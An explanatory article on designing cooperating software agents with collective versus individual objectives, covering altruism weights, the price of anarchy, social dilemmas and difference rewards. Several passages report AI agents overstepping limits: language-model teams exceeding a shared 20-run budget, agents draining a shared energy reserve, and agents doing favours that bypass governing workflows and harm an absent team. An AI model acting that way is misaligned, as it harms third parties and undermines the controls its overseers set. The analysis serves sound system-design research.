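# Collective and Individual Goals in Cooperating Software Agents: When Each Is the Better Design

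## What it means for software agents to seek collective or individual goals

A software agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve an objective. Agents book appointments, plan routes, bid in markets and run computing jobs, often alongside other agents that use the same calendar, road or budget. Their designers must decide whether each agent should pursue the good of the whole group, the good of its own user, or some mixture. Even when each agent serves its own user well, the combined result can leave everybody worse off. Serving the group instead requires a good deal of information about other people's needs, and an agent may give up something its own user was counting on.

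### One budget, four researchers

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a computing cluster on which four researchers have left work to run overnight. Nadia has 40 test runs that executives will rely on when they decide about a product launch on Monday. Viktor has ten experiments for the final version of a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks that keep a dashboard current. Rosa has a two-stage build for an experiment she has not yet scheduled. The 92 jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text the cluster uses to meter a language model's output), but the shared budget is 100 million.

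Each researcher has an agent that starts with that researcher's request and the cluster's rules. The jobs start by themselves within the first 25 minutes, so an agent that does nothing still uses up the budget. If every job ran at its planned speed, the budget would run out after a little over five hours, but nearly all of the jobs need about fifteen. One better plan is to run all of Nadia's runs and half of Viktor's, which would use 99 million tokens, while Omar and Rosa wait. Omar and Rosa have told their agents that they can give way on a tight night. But Omar's request doesn't mention Nadia's review, and his agent has no instruction to look after anyone except Omar.

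### Terms for describing the choice

The *user* of an agent is the person or organisation it acts for. *Group welfare* is the total benefit to all members of the group, or the negative of their total cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "welfare" for an aggregate measure of how far the agents in a group achieve their objectives, which has little to do with wellbeing. To compute group welfare, someone has to put different users' benefits on one scale. On the simulated cluster, the experimenters did this by giving each job a value based on the priority its owner had conveyed. They did not tell the agents these values.

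Agents have a *shared objective* when they all optimise the same goal, usually group welfare. Two agents can want the same thing without sharing an objective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two rivals that both want a prize only one can win, and contrast them with two teammates that share an objective because they win the prize together or not at all. The cluster's four agents resemble the rivals, since each tries to finish its own user's jobs from one budget. An *individual objective* belongs to one agent and usually comes from the user, though a designer who owns every agent may also assign separate targets.

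An *individually rational* agent takes the action that best serves its own objective, given what it expects the others to do. The group is in *equilibrium* when no agent can better serve its own objective by changing only its own action. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the group, and game theorists measure how far the worst one falls short of the best achievable outcome with a ratio called the *price of anarchy*.

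Much of that shortfall comes from *externalities*, the good or bad effects of an agent's action on others that its own objective leaves out. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a couple who share one car. When the husband takes it on a workday, his wife has no car. When she drives it to a baseball game at the weekend, he gets the empty garage he wanted for his carpentry, though she didn't go for his benefit. On the cluster, the externalities are mostly bad. A token used by one job is unavailable to the others, and when total demand passes the cluster's speed limit, the scheduler interrupts jobs and charges the shared budget again for the output they have to regenerate.

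In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example in which an automated assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This gives one user some flexibility, but if every assistant does it, hardly anyone can book a table. A related problem is *free-riding*, or benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of someone who keeps polluting the air but still breathes what others have kept clean. An agent that left all its jobs running while the other three trimmed theirs would also be free-riding.

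A *harmful emergent effect* is a bad outcome, for the group or for outsiders, that results from the agents' interaction rather than any single agent's fault. In the drained budget example, each agent that leaves its user's jobs alone acts defensibly, but by morning almost nobody has results.

### Goal, data and control

A designer can change an agent's goal, the data it sees, or its power to act without changing the other two. People who compare designs often change all three together and then attribute the results to the goal.

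On the simulated cluster, the agents have separate goals but share much of their data. Every agent can open a dashboard that lists each job, its owner, the tokens it has used and the remaining budget. The dashboard does not show how much a job matters, because the researchers explain that only to their own agents. Any agent may cancel any job, whoever owns it, and the only safeguard is a log of who did so. Sharing more data would not change the agents' goals. An agent that learned of Nadia's review could take it into account, or could use the knowledge to submit its own user's jobs before hers.

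A team can also share a goal without sharing data. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, by Durfee and Rosenschein, describes an early research system, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, in which each sensing station tracked vehicles in its own area and all the stations worked towards a single map. No station had any reason to withhold information or mislead the others. Even so, Durfee and Rosenschein warn that agents with only a local view can flood one another with superfluous messages and draw each other into unimportant work. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992) gives a similar example with people. Specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing may all want a good, profitable car and still disagree about how to make one, because each has different knowledge.

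Control is the hardest of the three to isolate. Paliskara and colleagues added a fifth agent to some of their teams, a lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to direct the budget to where it does the most good. In one version, only the lead can scale or cancel jobs. In the other, every agent keeps those powers and the lead gives advice. Comparing the two versions is a fair test of control because the lead's goal is the same in both and the researchers' requests are nearly the same. Comparing either version with a leaderless team doesn't isolate control, since adding the lead also adds a collective goal that no agent had before.

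The study's main comparison changes more than that. It compares the four agents with a *coordinator*, a single agent that acts for all the users. The coordinator sees all four requests at once, its instructions end with "Do your best for everyone", and no other agent can undo its decisions. If the coordinator does better, the score alone doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Mixing the two objectives

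Between the purely individual and the purely collective agent lies a continuous range. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, describe it with a single number, the *altruism weight* α, and credit Ledyard with perhaps the first published model of this kind. Written for payoffs, an agent's mixed objective is

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × group total

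The agent is purely selfish when α = 0 and purely collective when α = 1. Because the group total includes the agent's own payoff, the expression simplifies to own payoff + α × everyone else's payoff when the total is a plain sum. At α = 0.4, for example, a benefit of 10 to someone else counts as much as a benefit of 4 to the agent's own user.

For example, two agents, A and B, might each have to decide whether to pause a job for the night. When an agent pauses, its own user loses 2 and the other user gains capacity worth 5. If both agents cooperate by pausing, each user loses 2 and gains 5, for a net gain of 3. The table gives all four outcomes and the value that A's mixed objective assigns to each at two settings of α.

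| A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Group total | A's objective at α = 0.25 | A's objective at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | (3, 3) | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| cooperates | does not | (−2, 5) | 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| does not | cooperates | (5, −2) | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| does not | does not | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two selfish agents this is a social dilemma. Each gets 2 more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0), although both would prefer (3, 3). At α = 0.25, A still prefers not to cooperate, since this gives it 4.5 rather than 3.75 if B cooperates and 0 rather than −0.75 if B does not. At α = 0.5, A prefers to cooperate in both cases, and if B has the same weight, the only equilibrium is (3, 3).

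The turning point follows from the formula. Write c for the cost of cooperating and b for the benefit to the other agent. Cooperating changes A's own payoff by −c and the group total by b − c, so it changes A's mixed objective by

(1 − α)(−c) + α(b − c) = αb − c

This is zero or more exactly when α ≥ c/b, which here is 2/5 = 0.4. (At exactly 0.4 the agent is indifferent and is assumed to cooperate.) The condition doesn't depend on B's choice, because in this game A provides the same benefit whatever B does. The example is simpler in this respect than traffic or a market, where the value of giving way usually depends on how many others do.

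The threshold depends on the action, not the agent. An agent with α = 0.5 will give up 2 so that someone else gains 5, but it will not give up 4 for the same gain, because that would require a weight of 0.8. If the cost exceeds the benefit, even a fully collective agent rightly declines, because the group total would fall. The weight does not change anyone's actual payoffs. Chen and colleagues measure the group's performance by the original costs, not by the costs that altruistic players perceive.

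Researchers scale the weight differently, so it is risky to reuse a number from one work in another. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), an agent's objective is its own payoff plus α times the group total, and a game's "selfishness level" is the smallest α at which some equilibrium gives the group its best possible outcome. On that scale, the threshold for the 2-and-5 game is 2/3. Chen and colleagues discuss a third version, from Caragiannis and co-authors, which puts a weight of 1 − ξ on the agent's own cost and ξ on everyone else's. The threshold there is 2/7, which describes the same agent as 0.4 and 2/3 do on the other two scales.

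The formula has two practical limits. An agent cannot compare αb with c without some estimate of b, so a collective goal is of little use to an agent that knows nothing about the other users. Also, an agent built on a language model normally takes its objective from written instructions rather than a formula, so α only describes the trade-offs it makes. An observer would have to infer α from the agent's choices, which may not be consistent from one task to the next.

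### From common goals to mixed ones

The first researchers to study groups of agents mostly assumed α = 1 implicitly. They worked on distributed problem solving, which divides one large task among networked computers. In the Contract Net protocol, an agent with a task it could not do announced it to the network, suitable agents replied with honest estimates of how well they would perform, and the best bidder got the work. Agents received no payment and did not consider what they stood to gain.

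In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and complained that virtually everyone in the field had made it. One of their counterexamples is still relevant. It is an automated secretary that arranges a schedule with another secretary, human or automated, while properly representing its owner's wishes. In their own model, the agents can have different goals. Each one lists the joint outcomes it would accept, and any outcome that appears on every list can become a binding deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein later described such agents, for which α = 0, as having no explicit or implicit global notion of utility in their design.

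By 1992 the two camps were arguing openly. Durfee reports that critics called shared goals contrived, arguing that autonomous agents have to start out selfish and arrive at cooperation. Others replied that because the agents are artificial, their builders can give them common goals. This reply holds when a single builder makes all the agents, but not for Rosenschein and Genesereth's secretary, which has to deal with whatever agent the other office has installed.

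An observer may not be able to tell whether agents are seeking collective or individual goals. Durfee and Rosenschein point out that benevolent agents can get in each other's way so badly that they look uncooperative. In the Contract Net, for example, an important task can go unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with work that others could have done.

The opposite mistake is also possible, and it came up when a panel at a 1996 British workshop disagreed about how to define cooperation (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997, *On cooperation in multi-agent systems*). Franklin was willing to include robots that gather scattered pucks, although each one only drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and turns. The robots appear to be working together, but from their side there is no joint effort. For Doran, cooperation occurs when agents' actions tend to achieve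 a common goal that none could reach alone, or advance other agents' goals as well as their own, whether or not the agents intend this. Norman did require intention, and gave the example of a lorry that moves to the inside lane as a car comes up behind. The car's driver sees a courtesy, but the lorry driver may only be heading for the next exit.

For a designer, Norman's stricter test matters most when conditions change. A driver who moved over for an exit won't move over where there is no exit, and agents' separate goals that are compatible now may conflict when the budget shrinks. But agents can intend to cooperate without having a collective goal. Norman also described two airlines that agree to combine their routes, each with the individual goal of increasing its profit.

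In *How Cooperative Should I Be?*, a 2002 University of Massachusetts report, Zhang, Lesser and Wagner predicted that agents in real systems would be neither fully cooperative nor fully self-interested. Agents from different organisations would form temporary teams and expect to deal with one another again, so even a self-interested organisation would have reason to cooperate to some extent. Within a single organisation, a fully cooperative agent would have to track every other agent's interests and the state of every goal, which takes more computing and communication than it has. An agent with an incomplete view of the whole might therefore help the organisation more by cooperating partially.

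Their model gives each agent a weight on another agent's gain, which plays the same role as α. In one example, a hardware supplier has time for only one of two orders. A computer maker's order pays the supplier 3 and is worth 10 to the maker, while an outside customer's order pays 9. Serving the maker costs the supplier 6 and gives the maker 10, so the threshold is 0.6. A supplier with a weight of 1 therefore serves the maker, while one with a weight of 0.5 serves the outside customer. If the outside offer drops to 7, the threshold falls to 0.4 and the supplier with a weight of 0.5 also serves the maker.

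Zhang and colleagues then simulated this supplier, a transport agent and the computer maker on 48 sets of randomly generated tasks. The three agents' combined payoff was 1,649 when the supplier and the transport agent were both selfish, 1,886 when both were half-cooperative and 2,022 when both were fully cooperative. When the two went from selfish to fully cooperative, the computer maker's payoff rose from 218 to 842, while the supplier's fell from 575 to 415 and the transport agent's from 856 to 766.

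## Working out how the agents' goals interact and what harm can follow

Other groups of agents would gain far less from a collective goal than the simulated supplier and its partners did. Some would gain nothing, because the actions that serve each user already serve everyone. A designer therefore has to work out how the agents' goals interact before deciding which goals to give them.

### Users, resources, effects and outsiders

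The diagnosis starts by listing the users, the resources their agents share, the effects of each agent's actions on the other users, and the outsiders those actions could harm. On the simulated cluster, the users are the four researchers. They share the token budget and the cluster's speed limit, which is easy to overlook because nobody asks for a share of it. The main effects on other users are lost tokens and interrupted jobs. The outsiders include the executives waiting for Nadia's results and anyone who relies on Omar's dashboard.

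The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of separate goals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) treats an objective as individual only if the agent could pursue it even against the other agents or the wider system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together share one goal, even though they have different jobs.

The list includes outsiders because agents can harm them by helping one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents with separate objectives and no explicit incentive to cooperate. They often did each other favours anyway, using only actions they had permission to take but bypassing the workflow meant to govern those actions. Some favours caused avoidable harm to an absent team, but a designer who looked only at the two agents involved would have counted them as successes.

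### Five kinds of interaction

The next step is to take one decision at a time and ask what happens to the other users if an agent does what is best for its own user. The answer usually falls under one of five headings.

| Interaction | How to recognise it | Software example | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | What is best for each user is also best for the group | Agents run jobs on a cluster with capacity to spare | Little beyond ordinary mistakes |
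| Coordination | Users gain if the agents' actions fit together, and several combinations would do | Two coding agents edit the same file | Clashes, duplicated work, deadlock |
| Free-riding | Everyone benefits from something that somebody has to pay for | Several agents rely on a test suite that none of them maintains | The work goes undone, or the same user always pays |
| Congestion | Each extra use makes a resource slower or scarcer for others | Agents all send requests to the fastest server | Overload, delay, an exhausted supply |
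| Direct conflict | Whatever one user gains, another loses | Two booking agents want the last meeting room | Effort wasted on the contest, blocking, sabotage |

In a pure direct conflict, the group total is the same whoever wins, so a collective goal saves only the resources the agents would have used to compete. If one user needs the meeting room more than the other, the conflict is no longer pure, and agents with a collective goal can raise the total by giving that user the room.

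Hammond and colleagues instead divide the failures into three kinds. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This definition covers free-riding and congestion but not the pure contest in the last row of the table, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate, usually at the expense of outsiders, where the designers wanted them to compete.

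The distinction matters because a shared objective doesn't help agents that already have one. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, acting as drivers who had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Giving each driver more concern for the other would not have helped, because both already had the goal of letting the vehicle through and needed a common convention.

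### The price of anarchy

For the other kinds of interaction, the price of anarchy suggests how much the group could gain from a collective goal. It is the group's cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost any plan could achieve. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) credits the measure to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999, but the standard example goes back to the economist Pigou in 1920.

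Many drivers travel between the same two places, and no single driver noticeably affects the traffic. One road always takes 1 hour. The time on the other, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and 1 hour if they all do. The second road is never slower than the first, so selfish drivers all take it, and every trip takes 1 hour.

If only a share x takes the second road, those drivers spend x hours each and the rest spend 1 hour each:

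total delay = x · x + (1 − x) · 1

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The gap comes from an externality. A driver who joins the second road spends x hours on it and also slows everyone already there, which adds another x hours to the total. The trip therefore adds 2x hours for the group, which is more than the 1 hour a trip on the other road would add once more than half of the drivers are on the second road. Under the best plan, nobody is slower than when everyone chooses selfishly, and half of the drivers take half as long. But each driver on the fixed road could save half an hour by switching, so selfish drivers would not keep to the plan.

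Two servers can produce the same pattern if one always takes the same time and the other slows down with use. The figure of 4/3 is also the worst possible for any road network in which each road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic, provided each driver is a tiny part of that traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) proves that the worst case for straight-line delays rises to 5/2 when every agent is a sizeable part of the load. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) notes that the ratio can grow without limit as the delay curves get steeper. Response times on a nearly full server climb very steeply, so a designer should not count on 4/3 as a maximum.

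In one simulation, agents built on language models behaved like the drivers in the theory, though they may not always do so. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 such agents chose between two congestible routes to work on each of 20 simulated days. On the first day they all took the route that was faster when empty. Some then switched to the other, and the split settled where both routes took equally long, which is the selfish equilibrium.

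### Estimating the ratio in a real system

To estimate the ratio for a working system, a designer chooses a quantity the group should minimize, such as total waiting time, and averages it over many runs in which the agents follow their individual objectives. The designer then computes the best plan for the same demand, using everything known about every user, and divides the average by the plan's total. If runs average 120 hours of waiting and the best plan needs 100, the ratio is 1.2. This ratio describes typical runs, unlike the price of anarchy, which describes the worst equilibrium. It also tends to exaggerate what a collective goal would achieve, because the plan uses hindsight that real agents don't have.

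In a small system, a program can check every combination of actions. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, did this for 18,000 randomly generated problems, each with two to six agents. Every agent picks one resource, and the group receives a resource's value once, however many agents pick it. They compared every equilibrium with the best combination. Their ratios are below 1 because they measure benefit rather than cost. Even the worst equilibrium provably gives at least half of the best value, and on average it gave 95%. Agents that took turns improving their own choices reached 98% on average.

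However, each of those agents tried to maximise what it added to the group total, so the losses came from poor coordination rather than competing goals. In nearly half of the problems, every equilibrium was equally good, which also raised the averages. In the remaining 9,647 problems, the worst equilibrium averaged 91%. The results are good evidence that a worst-case guarantee can be far from typical performance, but they don't show that selfish agents do nearly as well.

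In a large system, the designer may have to settle for an upper bound on the price of anarchy. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of such a bound for traffic in Singapore. The estimate was between 1.11 and 1.22, so the actual price of anarchy there is probably even lower.

The ratio also depends on what the designer counts as cost. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) warns that adding the same amount to all costs can distort it arbitrarily. If both roads in Pigou's example lead to a bridge that takes another hour to cross, the selfish total becomes 2 and the best total 1.75, so the ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.14. The best plan still saves an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, so it is safer to report the saving alongside the ratio.

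When agents draw on the same resource repeatedly, the best plan has to cover the whole period. Hammond and colleagues report earlier tests of 15 language models in which groups shared fish stocks, pastures and a polluted environment. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied when such depletion starts and whether it is avoidable. They gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity service going. They warned the agents that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask them to protect the reserve. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve per round, and the experimenters varied only how fast it refilled.

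When the reserve could refill by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, no group ran it down. With a maximum of 11 kilowatt-hours, there was almost no shortfall. At 10, the reserve averaged 13% to 36% below the level at which it refills fastest, depending on the model, and at 9.17 it averaged 39% to 58% below. The reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 standard runs at 9.17. The same four agents thus went from an aligned interaction to a congested one with no change in their instructions.

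The researchers then computed two benchmarks. In one, a planner chose a policy for all four agents to maximise the group's service, and the reserve never fell below the sustaining level. In the other, each agent maximised only its own service. These selfish agents also preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the language models had. The second benchmark shows that selfish agents with enough patience would have avoided the damage, which a comparison with the planner alone would have missed. The experiment can't establish whether the models were impatient, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. It also doesn't show whether agents with a collective goal would have done better, because it didn't include any.

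### When each agent meets its own goal and the system fails

Some harm comes from how a designer divides the system's goal among the agents. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish between a global specification, which is what the designer wants from the whole system, and a local specification for each agent. The local specifications only approximate the global one, since agents see only part of the system and their interactions are hard to predict. They define a harmful emergent effect as behaviour that satisfies every local specification but violates the global one. Training or programming is a second source of error, because an agent may not fully meet even its local specification.

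Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to show this. In one, two agents have to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each coin, and each acts as if it were alone. One agent starts equally far from a coin above it and a coin to its right. If it goes right, the other agent gets there first. It then follows the other agent around the grid, reaching each coin too late and collecting nothing. In the other world, each agent has to reach a target in the opposite room. They arrive at the only door at the same moment and block each other until the run ends at 30 steps.

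The researchers repaired these failures without giving the agents a shared objective or making them negotiate. For agents that planned their routes, they changed the goals by penalizing some steps more heavily than others, which broke the tie between the two coins. For agents that had learned by trial and error, they changed the data the agents acted on, so that a coin seemed farther away if another agent stood in the path. Over 20 random arrangements of coins, 15 of which had shown the chasing problem, the repairs saved at least four steps on average. Similar changes cleared the doorway, and the agents then finished in about 13 or 17 steps, depending on their type. However, the worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed the repairs after seeing what had gone wrong.

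More recent work has found the same kind of failure in teams of language-model agents. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its own runs, but the team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times its allowance. When the agents could see a live count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. Having the surrounding software refuse the 21st run guaranteed that the team stayed within the limit, and its average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per version is very few. Still, these agents shared one goal and could see the total, but no one had control over it.

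*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they noticed harm that the same model would have acted on when working alone. This complicates the remedy for harmful favours in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, where restricting agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only redirected requests. If every agent keeps to its own task, a harm that falls between tasks may be nobody's job to prevent. A designer who restricts agents to their own tasks should therefore also decide which agent is responsible for the whole and give it the authority to act.

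### Agents that disturb one another indirectly

Agents can interfere with one another without communicating or even knowing that other agents exist. *Beyond Goal-Rationality* (Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, 2020) studies this in a simulated world with a river. Each agent wants two items, one on each side, and each item is worth 0.5. Two stones in the same spot make a bridge. An agent loses 0.1 for the first stone it places and 0.2 for the second, so an agent on its own can score at most 0.7. If two agents place one stone each, both score 0.9. If one agent places both, it scores 0.7, and the other crosses without placing any and scores 1.

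The agents learned through simulated evolution, in which the offspring of successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. Ten agents first learned to build the bridge alone. The researchers then put them in a shared world in 30 pairings and let them keep evolving. In every pairing, at least one agent changed what it had learned. Most often, one agent came to rely on the other's bridge and lost the ability to build its own. In one pairing, both agents had periods when they could no longer reach their goals.

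The price of anarchy is a poor guide to this because it compares only the outcomes agents settle into. It leaves out the time they spend failing before they settle, and what happens to an agent that has forgotten how to build if its partner disappears. Here the pair earns 1.8 by sharing the work and 1.7 with free-riding, and both outcomes are equilibria. The ratio is therefore 0.94, and by that measure alone a collective goal would seem to offer very little.

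Barnes and colleagues tried to steady the agents with what they call *traditional action*. A tenth of the time, the new agent was a typical member of its own population instead of the offspring of the most successful. In 100 further experiments with paired agents, this made performance fluctuate less, while average earnings stayed about the same (0.67, compared with 0.68 without it). The evidence is modest, since only one of the three measures of fluctuation differed significantly in a two-sided test. The energy experiment is a more recent case of indirect interference. Its agents could not communicate or observe each other's withdrawals, and affected one another only through the level of the reserve.

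### When the choice hardly matters

If the fixed road in Pigou's example takes 2 hours instead of 1, the total delay is x² + 2(1 − x), which is lowest when everyone takes the other road. Selfish drivers also choose that road, so individual and collective goals lead to the same actions, and the ratio of selfish to minimum total delay is 1. If the fixed road takes 1.5 hours, total delay is lowest when a quarter of the drivers use it, but the ratio is only about 1.07.

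Real differences can be smaller still. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026) gives an example with a fast server and a slow one. Selfish users leave the slow server idle, while the best plan sends it less than 1% of the load. The selfish arrangement costs about 0.4% more. That could be worth recovering on a very large computing bill, but for most systems it would not justify the work of collecting and combining every user's priorities.

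Heavier traffic doesn't always make selfish routing worse compared with planned routing. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* describes a class of simple road networks in which the ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time approaches 1 as traffic becomes very heavy, because selfish drivers end up spread across the roads almost as well as a planner would spread them. But *When is selfish routing bad?* constructs a network of parallel roads where the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

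The designer can treat the choice as unimportant if the ratio stays close to 1 across the whole range of likely demand, the absolute saving is small, and none of the outsiders on the list stands to be harmed. A test under normal conditions is not enough, because a small change in conditions can have a large effect. In the energy experiment, the reserve's shortfall rose from almost zero to between 13% and 36% when its maximum refill rate dropped by less than a tenth.

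## Choosing the objective when one designer controls every agent

The simplest case where the choice of goal matters is a single designer who writes every agent and cares only about group welfare, as an operator of planetary rovers or a company that runs its own servers might. The obvious design gives every agent group welfare as its objective, which sets the altruism weight to 1 for all of them. No agent then has a reason to harm the group. However, an agent that learns from its results has trouble telling what its own actions contributed, and the group can settle in an equilibrium far worse than the best available outcome.

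The remedies for both faults depend on separating group welfare from an agent's *payoff*, the score that the agent tries to raise. The designer can choose any payoff that leads the agents to good group welfare. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert contrast this freedom to choose the agents' motives with financial regulation, where a regulator can only add penalties to motives that traders already have.

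### Finding out what one agent contributed

Many of the agents in this research learn by trial and error, repeating actions that were followed by high payoffs. Suppose 100 such agents each receive the group total as their payoff. One of them has two possible actions, and the better one adds 1 more to the total than the other. The other 99 agents are also experimenting, so each one's contribution varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 99), which is much larger than the difference between the two actions. The agent would have to try each action about 800 times to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. In a group of ten, it would need about 70 tries of each.

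Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* describes the same pattern in practice. Rewarding every agent with the full group total works with a few agents but does not scale to hundreds or thousands. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* points out a similar weakness in share options. Options make what is good for the company good for the employee, but in a large company nobody can see the effect of their own work on the share price.

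Wolpert and Tumer ask two things of an agent's payoff. It should be *aligned* with group welfare, so that when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the agent's payoff rises exactly when group welfare rises. It should also be *learnable*, which means that it responds mainly to the agent's own actions. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, express learnability as a ratio:

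learnability = sensitivity of the payoff to the agent's own action ÷ sensitivity to the other agents' actions

The group total is perfectly aligned but hard to learn from in a large group. An agent's own output is easy to learn from but often misaligned, like the travel time of a driver in Pigou's example who ignores the delay to everyone else. In general, no payoff can be fully aligned and also independent of what the other agents do. The designer therefore looks for the most learnable payoff among the aligned ones, and a good candidate is the *difference reward*:

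difference reward = group welfare − group welfare without this agent

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it never changes which action is best. Subtracting it removes what the others would have achieved anyway. In the example with 100 agents, where contributions simply add up, the others' variation cancels out completely, leaving only the agent's own effect. Wolpert and Tumer called this payoff the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never lived. In Pigou's example, this payoff would count the delay each driver causes others as well as the driver's own travel time, which would lead drivers to the best plan.

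Tumer and colleagues give an example with two agents on a row of six squares. One token is worth 10 and another is worth 5, and each agent can move twice. Agent 2 can reach the 10 in one step or the 5 in two, while agent 1 can reach only the 10, in two steps. If each agent's payoff is the value of the tokens it collects, agent 2 takes the 10, agent 1 gets nothing and the total is 10. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own moves, so neither changes. With difference rewards, agent 2 earns nothing for taking the 10 when agent 1 is on its way to collect it. It earns 5 for the other token, which agent 1 can't reach, so it takes that one and the total is 15.

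Tumer and Agogino ran a larger version with 40 learning agents on a 20-by-20 grid and 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid. The agents had 20 or 32 moves per episode and trained for 1,000 episodes. Each token was worth between 0 and 1 and disappeared for the rest of the episode once an agent took it. In the first layout, the most valuable tokens lay in one corner. Agents with selfish payoffs all headed there, and the group collected less than it would have by moving at random. Agents that received the group total did slightly better but learned slowly, and they fell further behind as the group grew. Agents with difference rewards collected the most at both sizes, and the best version of these rewards came close to the optimum with 40 agents.

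They also performed best when the values sloped gently towards the corner and when valuable patches were scattered at random. Selfish agents did much better in the sloping layout, because the tokens they passed on the way were also worth collecting. Tumer and colleagues also cite earlier simulations of data networks in which the approach improved performance threefold over standard shortest-path routing.

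The best-performing version in the grid tests compared the agent's action with an average of the moves open to it, instead of removing the agent. A true average is hard to compute, since an agent with four possible moves at each of ten steps has over a million possible sequences. The agent also chooses differently once its payoff changes, which shifts the average again. In their own tests, Tumer and colleagues averaged over the latest move only, treating the four directions as equally likely, and this shortcut did no better than removing the agent.

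Calculating a difference reward requires working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. That is easy for a program that knows where every token lies. But on the simulated computing cluster, the designer would have to estimate how many more of Nadia's runs would have finished if Omar's dashboard checks had not used part of the budget. If those lost runs were worth more than the checks, Omar's agent would receive a negative difference reward for letting the checks run, giving it a clear signal to cancel them next time.

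A robot in a swarm senses only what is near it, so it may not be able to perceive the collective payoff. Kaminka (2025) turns that payoff into rewards that a robot can measure. When two robots get in each other's way, each learns from how quickly it resolved the encounter, how much working time it gained and an approximation of its effect on others. In some settings, the responses that maximize each robot's own reward are then also best for the swarm.

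### When everyone wants the best for the group and it still gets stuck

Clearer feedback doesn't help a group that has already settled in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents share three tasks, with x worth 1, y worth 0.99 and w worth 0.01. Agent 1 can do x or y, agent 2 can do x or w, and if both do x, its value counts only once. The table compares two ways of rewarding the agents, with agent 1's payoff first in each pair.

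| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Group welfare | Payoffs with equal shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | w | 1.01 | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0.01) |
| x | x | 1.00 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| y | w | 1.00 | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| y | x | 1.99 | (0.99, 1) | (0.99, 1) |

If both agents aim to maximize group welfare, they can still get stuck in the first row. Agent 1 would lower the total from 1.01 to 1 by switching to y alone, and agent 2 would do the same by switching to x alone. They could reach 1.99 only by switching together, so while they are stuck the group gets about half of what is possible.

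With equal shares, two agents on the same task each receive half its value. Agent 2 earns 0.01 in the first row and can earn 0.5 by joining agent 1 on x. That cuts agent 1's payoff from 1 to 0.5, so agent 1 moves to y for 0.99. The group's total is now 1.99. Neither agent gains by moving again, and this is the only equilibrium under equal shares.

The group escapes because agent 2 first lowers the total slightly, from 1.01 to 1. An aligned payoff never rewards such a step. Alignment prevents agents from working against the group, but it also keeps the group at any point where any one step would lower the total.

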